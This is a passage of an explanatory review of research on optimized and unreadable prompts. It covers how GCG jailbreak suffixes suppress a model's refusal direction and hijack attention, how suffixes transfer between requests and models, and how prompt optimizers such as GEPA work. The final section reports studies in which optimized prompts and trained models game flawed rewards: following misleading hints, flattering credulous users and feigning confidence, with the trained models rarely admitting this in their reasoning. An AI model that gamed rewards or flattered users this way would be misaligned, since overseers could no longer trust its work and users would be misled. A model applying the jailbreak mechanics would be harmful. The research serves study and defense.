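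Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins readable. In one version of the search, they added a penalty for improbable text. In another, they removed the tokens that did not occur in a body of English text, roughly 15,000 of the 32,000. The penalty produced fewer strange tokens but a worse match, and the penalized string beat the ordinary twin on only 30% of prompts. Removing tokens made no clear difference to the match. Neither change reliably produced sentences. One string from the reduced vocabulary was "dess DISifferent doesactive listeningouv from regularLE catalog".

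That could mean that readable prompts are worse at this job, or that GCG is bad at finding them. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, found evidence for the second explanation. They looked for questions that would make a model with a billion parameters give a certain short answer, such as "Roger Federer". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question q given an answer a is proportional to P(a | q) · P(q). The likeliest question is therefore the one that minimizes

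−ln P(a | q) − ln P(q).

GCG normally minimizes only the first term, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that leaving out the second causes gibberish. But when they had GCG minimize both terms, starting from random tokens, it still produced gibberish, so the objective can't be the whole explanation.

Their own method starts from a readable question, which a second model proposes by working backwards from the answer. The method then changes, inserts or deletes tokens, and tends to keep the edits that raise the combined probability. Across 371 answers, it produced the most fluent questions of any method, and they made the intended answer only slightly less likely than the original questions did. For Federer it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", though not all of its questions were this clear. GCG came close to these results when it started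 from the same kind of readable question and used both terms.

The starting point therefore matters as well as the objective, and a search that begins near readable prompts can find them. Plain GCG still made the answers more likely than any other method or the original questions did. This helps someone who wants to force a particular answer, but not someone who wants to imitate a prompt, because a string that makes the answer more likely than the original prompt did is also a poor imitation. The experiment used a small model and short factual answers, so it is still unclear whether readable prompts could match evil twins on longer answers.

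### Keeping the facts in a garbled text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about unreadable strings in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They asked whether a model can take facts from such a string and reason with them, and whether it can learn from one.

They garble a text by shuffling its words, scattering exclamation marks among them, and then swapping tokens with a search based on GCG. The search favors strings that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B would most probably turn back into the original when asked to translate them into ordinary language. One original was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected the". The full string still contains all four numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", but their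 order no longer shows which animal has 14 arms.

Duan and colleagues then asked plain-English questions about the garbled texts. One set had 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so that no model could answer from memory. The other had 100 easy arithmetic problems. Five models that had played no part in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, scored on average:

| Test | Original text | Shuffled words | Optimized string |
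|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search starts from the shuffled text, which contains all the original words. The optimized strings beat the shuffled text by 26 and 27 points, which is the paper's best evidence that they preserve more than a collection of keywords. These gains may come partly from undoing the shuffling. For example, in the garbled version of a sentence about a company's stock price, "stock", "price" and "Inc." are back in their original order.

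Another comparison is less useful because shortening a problem can remove information needed to solve it. Duan and colleagues cut the arithmetic problems to the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model. Llama-3-8B solved 12% of the shortened problems, compared with 50% of the garbled versions. For example, the shortened problem about Carly has lost the number 14, so it can only be solved by luck.

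The original words seem to be essential. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain some of them, and that results were much worse when the search excluded them. They also compare models only with each other, not with people answering the same questions, so it's hard to say how much of what the models extract is beyond a human reader. Someone with enough time could probably solve a fair number of the arithmetic problems.

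### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also used the strings as training data. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them. The team then trained three models on garbled versions of the short instructions, leaving the answers in ordinary language. For comparison, they trained the same models on the short instructions, on random tokens and on empty instructions.

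In a test where GPT-4o chose between two models' replies, the models trained on garbled instructions won 47% to 52% of the time against those trained on ordinary ones, which is about even. On MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many older ones, the overall scores were:

| Training instructions | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
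| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The models did almost as well with the garbled instructions as with the ordinary ones, but the two smaller models also did almost as well with no instructions. Those two apparently learned most of what they needed from the answers. The Llama-3-70B results are much better evidence, because ordinary instructions raised its score by 13 points and the garbled ones raised it by nearly 12.

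A likely reason is that the garbled instructions still indicate the topic. If an instruction contains "soil" and the answer is about soil, the model can learn that its answers should fit the request, whereas random tokens would teach it to ignore the request. Training on shuffled instructions would have tested this explanation, but Duan and colleagues, who used shuffled text as a baseline for question answering, did not use it in this experiment.

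Another of their training experiments suggests that models can get better at reading the garbled format. After training on garbled arithmetic problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the ordinary versions. The garbled strings must therefore share something a model can learn, though it could be as simple as which fragments to skip.

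### What "feature" means

The title of Duan and colleagues' paper alludes to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied images that classifiers mislabel after a small, carefully chosen change. They attribute these mistakes to "features", patterns in ordinary image data that help to predict the correct label but that people cannot make sense of. Classifiers trained on images containing only such patterns still performed well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes this result, arguing that if the patterns were as useful as natural image features, models should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

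Duan and colleagues use "feature" more loosely, for anything in a string that a model can use. An article from their university, NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read*, says the strings may represent "hidden, latent features" that models can use for learning and reasoning. But the search starts with the words of a meaningful sentence and rewards strings that preserve its meaning, so we would expect the result to contain usable information. Ilyas and colleagues' features, by contrast, are already present in ordinary images and help to classify them. To show the same for language, Duan and colleagues would need to find patterns in ordinary text that people overlook and that still help a model once the recognizable words are gone. They came closest to such a test when they tried to do without the original words, but the attempt went badly, which they attribute to the limits of the search.

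## What a model does with an unreadable string

An unreadable string can have the same effect as an ordinary prompt, or make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers investigate how this happens by deleting and replacing the string's tokens and measuring what changes inside the model.

### Taking a string apart

Rakotonirina and colleagues have done the most detailed work on the tokens themselves. They had Pythia-6.9B, a model that only continues text, finish each of a set of Wikipedia passages cut off mid-sentence. They then used a version of GCG to search for ten-token strings that would produce the same continuation word for word, and found 208. One of them is "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", after which the model writes ", as if they were a single bird."

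They first deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, which lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the ones that remained. Some tokens were probably spare because the search has to fill all ten places, even if seven would be enough. The share of strings with spare tokens ranged from 27% for the chat model OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86% for Pythia-12B.

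Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. In the example, changing "Several" to "Accordingly" has no effect, while changing "feather" to "bands" makes the model write "a single band". In another string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" turns "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Only about 3% of cases involved a change to a single word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

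From these tests, Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish four roles:

| Role | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Almost always changes the continuation | Almost always changes the continuation |
| Keyword | Changes the continuation | No change with a few substitutes, usually related in meaning |
| Filler | Changes the continuation | No change with many substitutes, often unrelated |
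| Prunable token | No change | Not tested |

"Filler" is a slightly misleading name. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer working substitutes out of 10,000, and the average was about 300. The examples label a token a filler if it has more than 50 working substitutes, so a token can get this label even if 99% of the alternatives break the string. The test is strict, however, because any change to the continuation counts as a failure.

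The last token matters so much because it leads into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair that joins the string to the continuation, such as "collectively" and the comma after it, is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text. We would expect this from a model that is finishing a sentence. The last token may not matter in the same way for chat models, because fixed marker tokens normally separate the user's text from the answer.

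Token order also matters. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the average overlap between the new and old continuations was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised this only to 0.06. The strings are therefore more than collections of keywords, although shuffling also breaks up words made of several tokens, which could explain some of the change.

The original Wikipedia prompts responded to these tests in much the same way. Over 99% of them could lose tokens without changing the continuation, and on average they lost 61% of their length. What was left often looked like a telegram or a list of words. Shuffling the tokens was just as destructive, and the last token was even more important than in the unreadable strings. So the four roles seem to describe how these models handle text in general, and a search that ignores readability ends up with the tokens that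 matter plus some that could be removed.

### Explaining a string after the fact

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which tokens are important. Tokens that people marked as important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people clearly did better than guessing.

But the four people who made these judgments were the researchers themselves, and they could see the continuation as they worked. Anyone who knows that the model wrote about "a single bird" will pick out "feather". A reviewer who saw only the string would have to guess that it leads to a bird rather than a choir or a football crowd. The test shows that people can partly explain a string's effect once they know it, which is much easier than predicting it. Even with this advantage, all four agreed on only 63% of the tokens in a sample of 50.

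A better test would give outside readers the string alone and ask them to choose its continuation from several options. The keywords would probably help them do better than chance, since "Phoenix" is a good clue to Arizona.

### How optimized prompts differ from ordinary ones

These strings can be just as hard to understand without the word fragments that seem to cause much of their strangeness. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model with a whole-word vocabulary on simple children's stories, then searched for evil twins of sentences from the stories. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search found a string of 19 words and a final period, beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz".

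They measured each token's influence by removing it and calculating the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. In the string above, the final period scores 16.2, "Bee" scores 2.8, and every other token scores below 1. In the original sentence, the period scores 14.8 and "Tom" scores 7.7. They also found that in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, one token had far more influence than the rest in both optimized and ordinary prompts, most often a noun or a punctuation mark. Punctuation usually comes at the end of a prompt, so this fits Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding about the last token.

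The optimized prompts also contained rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts, at least in the two models for which the team had the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned less about rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a search with no preference for common words will mostly pick rare ones. Comparing the tokens in the optimized prompts with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would help to settle this.

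Optimized prompts also differ from ordinary ones in the vectors they produce inside the model, called activations. Melamed and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart using the activations at each prompt's last token. It was highly accurate even when it could use only a few of the numbers in each vector. Oddly, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from random ones, so it is unclear what it detects.

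The optimized prompts don't seem to depend especially on these numbers, whatever they represent. When the team set the numbers to zero, the model's predictions usually changed by similar amounts for both kinds of prompt. This contradicted the team's hypothesis that the optimized prompts would be more fragile.

Melamed and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, and compared each optimized prompt with its ordinary counterpart. In chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few layers. The agreement at the end is expected, because the search selected the strings for it. If the conversion is accurate for the middle layers, the model reaches a similar answer through different intermediate steps.

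### The refusal direction

Jailbreak suffixes are easier to study in one respect, because researchers know which behavior they change and can look for the part of the activations that controls it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the part that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They gave each model 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the marker tokens between the request and the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

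r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless),

where x is the activation vector for one request. Each layer and each marker token gives its own candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

The projection of an activation vector x onto this direction is r̂ · x, where r̂ is r divided by its own length. It measures how far x points toward refusal. Subtracting that part from the vector gives

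x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

whose projection is zero. Suppose that activations had only two numbers and r were (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 5 = 7, and subtracting 7 times r̂ leaves (0.8, −0.6).

When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the projection onto r throughout a model, it refused harmful requests much less often. When they added r to the activations for harmless requests, it refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like harm or danger.

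They then tested one jailbreak suffix on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly toward refusal both for the requests alone and for those with random tokens. With the suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

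The suffix also changed what the model attended to. Attention works through many parallel units, called heads. In the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, attention shifted from the request toward the suffix. This suggested that the request has less influence on the model's decision because the suffix takes its place.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one small model is limited evidence. They also mention earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a different internal measure of harmfulness, so a model might still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. A single direction may also be too simple an account of refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, list later studies that describe refusal as involving several directions or as conditional.

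### The path from the suffix to the answer

A year later, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined the role of attention on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to generate 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

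Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another, and it can carry information from a suffix to the answer along several paths. The information can pass through the marker tokens just before the answer, or go directly to the answer's tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts that had worked and blocked one path at a time. Blocking the path from the suffix to the marker tokens made almost all of the prompts fail, while blocking the others only occasionally had an effect.

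The suffix must do more than make the model begin its answer with a word like "Sure". The team wrote an agreeable opening into the answer and blocked the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the prompts that had worked then failed.

They also tried to restore the effect by taking 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one that had worked and one that had failed, and copying the attention output at the marker tokens from the first to the second. Most of the failed prompts then worked. Nearly all of the suffix's effect seems to pass through these few tokens before the model starts writing.

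How much of the information at the last marker token comes from the suffix? The output of attention there, y, is a sum of vectors contributed by the earlier tokens. If the suffix tokens together contribute s, their share is

D = (s · y) / (y · y).

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), then y is (4, 0). The suffix's share is 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's share is 0.25.

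In the upper half of Gemma2-2B's layers, GCG suffixes had a share about 1.5 times as large as that of other text added in the same place, including style instructions and handwritten jailbreak prompts. When a suffix worked, the request's share was close to zero in some layers. These results, from 100 suffixes, support the explanation that Arditi and colleagues' example suggested from one.

Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The relationship also held when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the share only on prompts that the model had refused, so it does not just reflect whether an attack succeeded. But a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

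Weakening the path also works as a defense. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the marker tokens by attention weight and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. They tested this on prompts chosen so that about 60% worked on the unmodified model. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by 2.2 points at most, so ordinary prompts apparently don't rely much on these contributions. But all the suffixes came from searches on unmodified models, and the defense might do worse against suffixes optimized with it in place.

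Other text can affect refusal without drawing attention in this way. Zhang and colleagues took prompts that eight models had answered and added one word at the end that named something harmful but unrelated to the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the only model they studied in detail, the marker tokens attended no more to the harmful word than to a neutral one. Most of the change in the activations came from the part of the late layers that processes each position separately, and only about 1% came from direct attention to the word. The suffix experiments used other models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a few tokens can change whether a model refuses through more than one mechanism.

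### Why a suffix works on other requests

A suffix that the search found for one request will often work on another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) observed in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that a suffix can even fail on its own request and succeed on others. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

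They tested three properties as predictors of success, all based on the refusal direction:

- Refusal connectivity is the projection of the request's activations onto the refusal direction when there is no suffix.
- Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers this projection.
- Orthogonal shift is the distance that the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

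In the earlier example with two numbers, the activation (5, 5) had a projection of 7, which is its refusal connectivity. If a suffix changes the activation to (4, −1), the projection falls to 1.6, so the push is 5.4. The shift at right angles is 2.8.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a suffix will work on a new request. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when one property is a standard deviation above its average and the others are at theirs:

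| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.18. The push is the most consistent predictor. On Qwen2.5-3B, increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21. The orthogonal shift matters less, and its effect is positive in two models and negative in the other two.

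A suffix made for one request works only slightly better on new requests that are similar in meaning. In every model, this similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how well the suffix worked on the new request.

Refusal connectivity and suffix push overlap by definition, since the push is the projection without the suffix minus the projection with it. If two requests receive the same push, the request that starts with the higher projection also ends with the higher projection. The results may therefore depend largely on where the activations end up. This would explain why refusal connectivity had a clear effect only in Vicuna when Ball and colleagues tested it alone.

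The push is also of limited use as an explanation, because researchers have to measure it on the same prompt whose outcome they want to predict, just before the model answers. They can then see that a suffix works by moving the activations away from refusal, which fits the causal experiments of Arditi and colleagues. But they can't tell from a new suffix's text whether its push will be large.

### Transfer between models

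Success on a different model is harder to explain, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to arrange their activations in the same way. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why attacks on text can transfer when attacks on activations, which fit only one model's internal vectors, do not. Models trained on similar data learn to respond to text in similar ways, even if their internal vectors are different.

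They prove this for a simple pair of networks. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects both outputs equally. But adding the same vector δ to both internal vectors changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which can differ.

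For example, suppose the first network stores two numbers and outputs the first, while the second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1 but has no effect on the second network's output. With longer vectors, a change chosen for one network is very unlikely to work on the other by chance. If Q is a random rotation of vectors with 2,560 numbers, the most effective change for the first network has an effect on the second that averages about 1.6% of the intended size and is in the wrong direction half the time.

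Results from experiments with language models are mostly consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models that use vectors of the same length. The prompts almost never worked on those models, but they did work across 13 closely related versions of a Llama 3 model, which differed only by a short period of extra training and had very similar activations. The soft prompts were unstable even on the models they were made for, so their failures on other models are limited evidence.

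For text, the team ran GCG on pairs of models that accept images as well as words. A single suffix could work on 100% of the requests to one new model and none of the requests to another. The proof doesn't predict such a wide range, because it assumes the two networks agree on every input. Real models have learned to agree on ordinary text, but an unreadable string is unlike anything in their training data, so we would expect them to differ on it.

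Other evidence also suggests that it is hard to find suffixes that work on many models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches of Zou and colleagues and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. Some worked on models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. On average, they had no effect on three models whose developers had also used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. These were Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and a version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

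These results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues as much as the title suggests. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They also used a stricter test of success, in which a classifier had to judge the reply harmful, and they included more models with preference training. They say that suffixes that transfer more widely may exist, and claim only that GCG does not reliably find them. They ran three searches for each set of models, so they could easily have missed a few strong suffixes.

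"Universal" also has two meanings in this literature: working on many requests or working on many models. The best suffixes of Ben-Tov and colleagues are universal in the first sense, which is little evidence that they would work on another model. Meade and colleagues tested transfer between models. The receiving model also matters a great deal. When Ball and colleagues moved suffixes between two of their models, those from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than those from Qwen worked on Llama. Even without a change of model, suffixes worked on new requests most often on Qwen.

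### Why these tokens?

Deleting and replacing tokens shows which parts of a string matter. For jailbreak suffixes, researchers also know that the suffix affects the answer mainly by drawing attention, and that it moves the model's activations away from refusal. They can't yet explain why one sequence of 20 tokens has these effects while another that looks just as meaningless has neither. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for instance, measured the size of the suffix's contribution but left its direction for later work.

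*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gets a little closer to an explanation by splitting activations into simpler components, some related to harm and others to refusal. A few tokens in a suffix can affect the refusal components in much the same way as directly suppressing the harm components does. This narrows the search to particular tokens, but it again describes their effect without explaining why they have it.

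Single words are a simpler case, but even their effects are hard to judge by reading. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 71,583 words moves Qwen3.5-4B's activations toward or away from refusal. A simple statistical model could predict these effects fairly well from the words' vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But when the researchers picked 24 words from categories such as education and fiction that they expected to make refusals less likely, none of the categories had a clear effect in that direction. The rankings also varied between models, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between Qwen3.5-4B and the other seven. In a suffix, each token's effect also depends on its neighbors and their order, so a table of single words would not be enough to predict the effect of the whole string.

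## What automated prompt optimizers write

Most people who search for prompts automatically want a model to do a task more accurately, not to break its safety training. They use a prompt optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best on the task. Some optimizers produce gibberish and others produce ordinary prose, mainly because they propose new prompts in different ways.

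### Choosing tokens or rewriting prose

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small language model, distilGPT-2, to pick the tokens of a prompt one by one. The model's own weights stay fixed, but an extra layer just before its output is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to a high reward. The reward depends on how well another model does its task when given the prompt, so RLPrompt, unlike GCG, doesn't need that other model's gradients.

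For classification, Deng and colleagues base the reward on the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. If a positive review gets 0.6 for "great" and 0.4 for "terrible", the difference is 0.2. They multiply this difference by a larger number when the answer is correct. They avoided rewarding the correct label's probability alone, because the search might then find a prompt that makes one label very likely whatever the input.

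The prompts were two or five tokens long. With 16 labeled examples per category, the five-token prompts were more accurate than handwritten ones on every dataset in the main comparison. They were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet they kept much of their effect when used with other models. DistilGPT-2 was trained on human text and could have produced readable prompts, but the reward did not measure readability, so training could override the model's tendency to write fluently.

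In OPRO (2023), DSPy and GEPA, a language model writes whole candidate prompts. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), all three propose prompts, score each on a small batch of labeled examples, and keep the best for the next round. DSPy is a framework for building programs out of calls to language models, and GEPA is one of its standard optimizers, according to *Object Aligner* (2026).

In these systems, the scores determine which prompts are kept but don't change the model that writes them. That model has learned to write instructions much as people do, so its proposals are usually prose. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) notes, however, that OPRO finds unintuitive phrases that improve performance but are difficult to develop further.

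### How GEPA improves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed their optimizer to use written feedback as well as scores. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the task model with this prompt on a few training examples. Record its reasoning, answers and scores, along with any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
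3. Show a language model the prompt and the record, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same examples, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Score the new prompt on a separate set of selection examples, and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection examples.

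In step 1, GEPA chooses among prompts that have the top score on at least one selection example. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A leads on two examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A for revision with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. It never picks C, although it would return C if the search ended now. This keeps different strategies in the search. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 12 points, while a version that always revised the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.

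One starting prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, read "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized version is several hundred words long. It contains an explanation of what the second search is for, advice against merely paraphrasing the question, and an example in which the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark rose from 38% to 69%. Someone new to the task could follow these instructions, and a reader would expect them to help.

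Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 65.2%. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B raised the same average to 62.0%, so most of the benefit carried over to a different model. We would expect this if the prompts work through their meaning, but it doesn't prove that they do, since RLPrompt's gibberish prompts also transfer between models.

GEPA can also find readable text with a hidden effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, so GEPA searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The prompt still had to describe the task correctly. GEPA added remarks about honey, the Nile and the sleeping habits of dolphins, and accuracy on 30 new problems fell from 76% to 10%.

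Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction where the answer should have been, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had lost its mathematical ability. Few readers would have predicted this result, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to the combination of trivia and a strict format. But GEPA had also reworded the format instruction, which may account for part of the drop.

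An optimizer can also make a prompt worse by accident. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. GEPA keeps the starting prompt as a candidate and returns the prompt that scores highest on its selection examples, so those scores were presumably misleading.

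### The Star Trek prompt

Some optimized prompts are readable but have no obvious connection to the task. In an early and often-quoted study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) compared handwritten encouragement with prompts that models wrote for themselves using DSPy. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B on sets of 10 to 100 questions from GSM8K. The handwritten prompts were 60 combinations of phrases such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!"

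The highest-scoring optimized prompt was produced with Llama-2-70B on a set of 50 questions. It begins "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence", and the model's answer has to start with a captain's log entry. Battle and Gollapudi remarked that expressing an affinity for Star Trek apparently improved the model's mathematical reasoning.

Luck is a simpler explanation. An optimizer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, which is likely to be higher than that prompt's true accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%. On a set of 50 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 73% on average, but only about 60% on new questions. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

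The results fit this explanation well. With the Star Trek prompt, the model scored 66% on the questions used to find the prompt but 52% on 50 new ones. It scored 60% on the new questions with no system message (general instructions given before the question). That four-question gap is too small to show that the prompt did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The other optimized prompts did little better. Across the three models and four set sizes, they scored higher on new questions than no system message in three cases, tied in three and scored lower in six. Battle and Gollapudi still recommended automatic optimization over handwritten encouragement. They ranked the prompts by their average score on the old and new questions, and this average includes the lucky score that got the prompt selected.

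Luck can't explain every case. *Prompt Selection Matters* (Abraham, Arnal and Marie, 2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label social media posts and news articles, and tested its prompts on much more data. Its optimizer started by asking the model to rephrase a prompt. In each of 15 rounds, it scored eight versions on 400 labeled texts and had the model rephrase the best two.

For hate speech, the original prompt began "Classify the following message as hateful if it contains hate speech". The optimized one began "Check for hate speech in the following message to determine if it is hateful". On the roughly 2,600 tweets that the search had not used, accuracy was 57.0% with the original and 62.5% with the optimized version, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Still, the best handwritten prompt for hate speech, which asked the model to explain its reasoning first, reached 65.2%. On a task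 about positive and negative feelings, optimization raised accuracy from 60.5% to 70.0%. Abraham and colleagues report that the final prompts generally differed little from the originals.

Batorski and colleagues also tested their prompts, which deliberately avoid the task's vocabulary, on separate questions. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with PromptWizard, an optimizer that does describe the task, and 60.1% with the best standard prompt. The two smallest models did slightly worse with the prompts that avoid task vocabulary than with the best standard prompt.

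Some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on GSM8K, which is low for a recent model of this size, so it may have lost points for reasons other than arithmetic. The optimized prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 14% on GSM8K with a prompt optimized for medical questions, compared with 90% with one optimized for arithmetic.

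### Prompts that describe an exploit

If the score is flawed, an optimizer may raise it without improving performance on the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. With an optimizer such as GEPA, the trick has to go into the prompt, where someone might be able to read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three tasks with rewards that encourage cheating:

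- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The reward favored following the hint.
- In simulated conversations, users brought up false or speculative ideas. The reward favored agreeing with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with skeptical users.
- In a word game, the model built chains such as "rock, roll, dice" and then criticized its own links. A second model graded the result and could reject links if the criticism mentioned flaws, so the reward favored false confidence.

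They ran GEPA on each task and also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. They then checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before answering. A "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the exploit. On all three tasks, trained models that cheated at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

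One prompt from the simulated conversations tells the model to look for signs that the user consults professionals or follows advice without review, then to debunk the ideas of skeptics and validate those of believers. In their reasoning, the trained models very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust.

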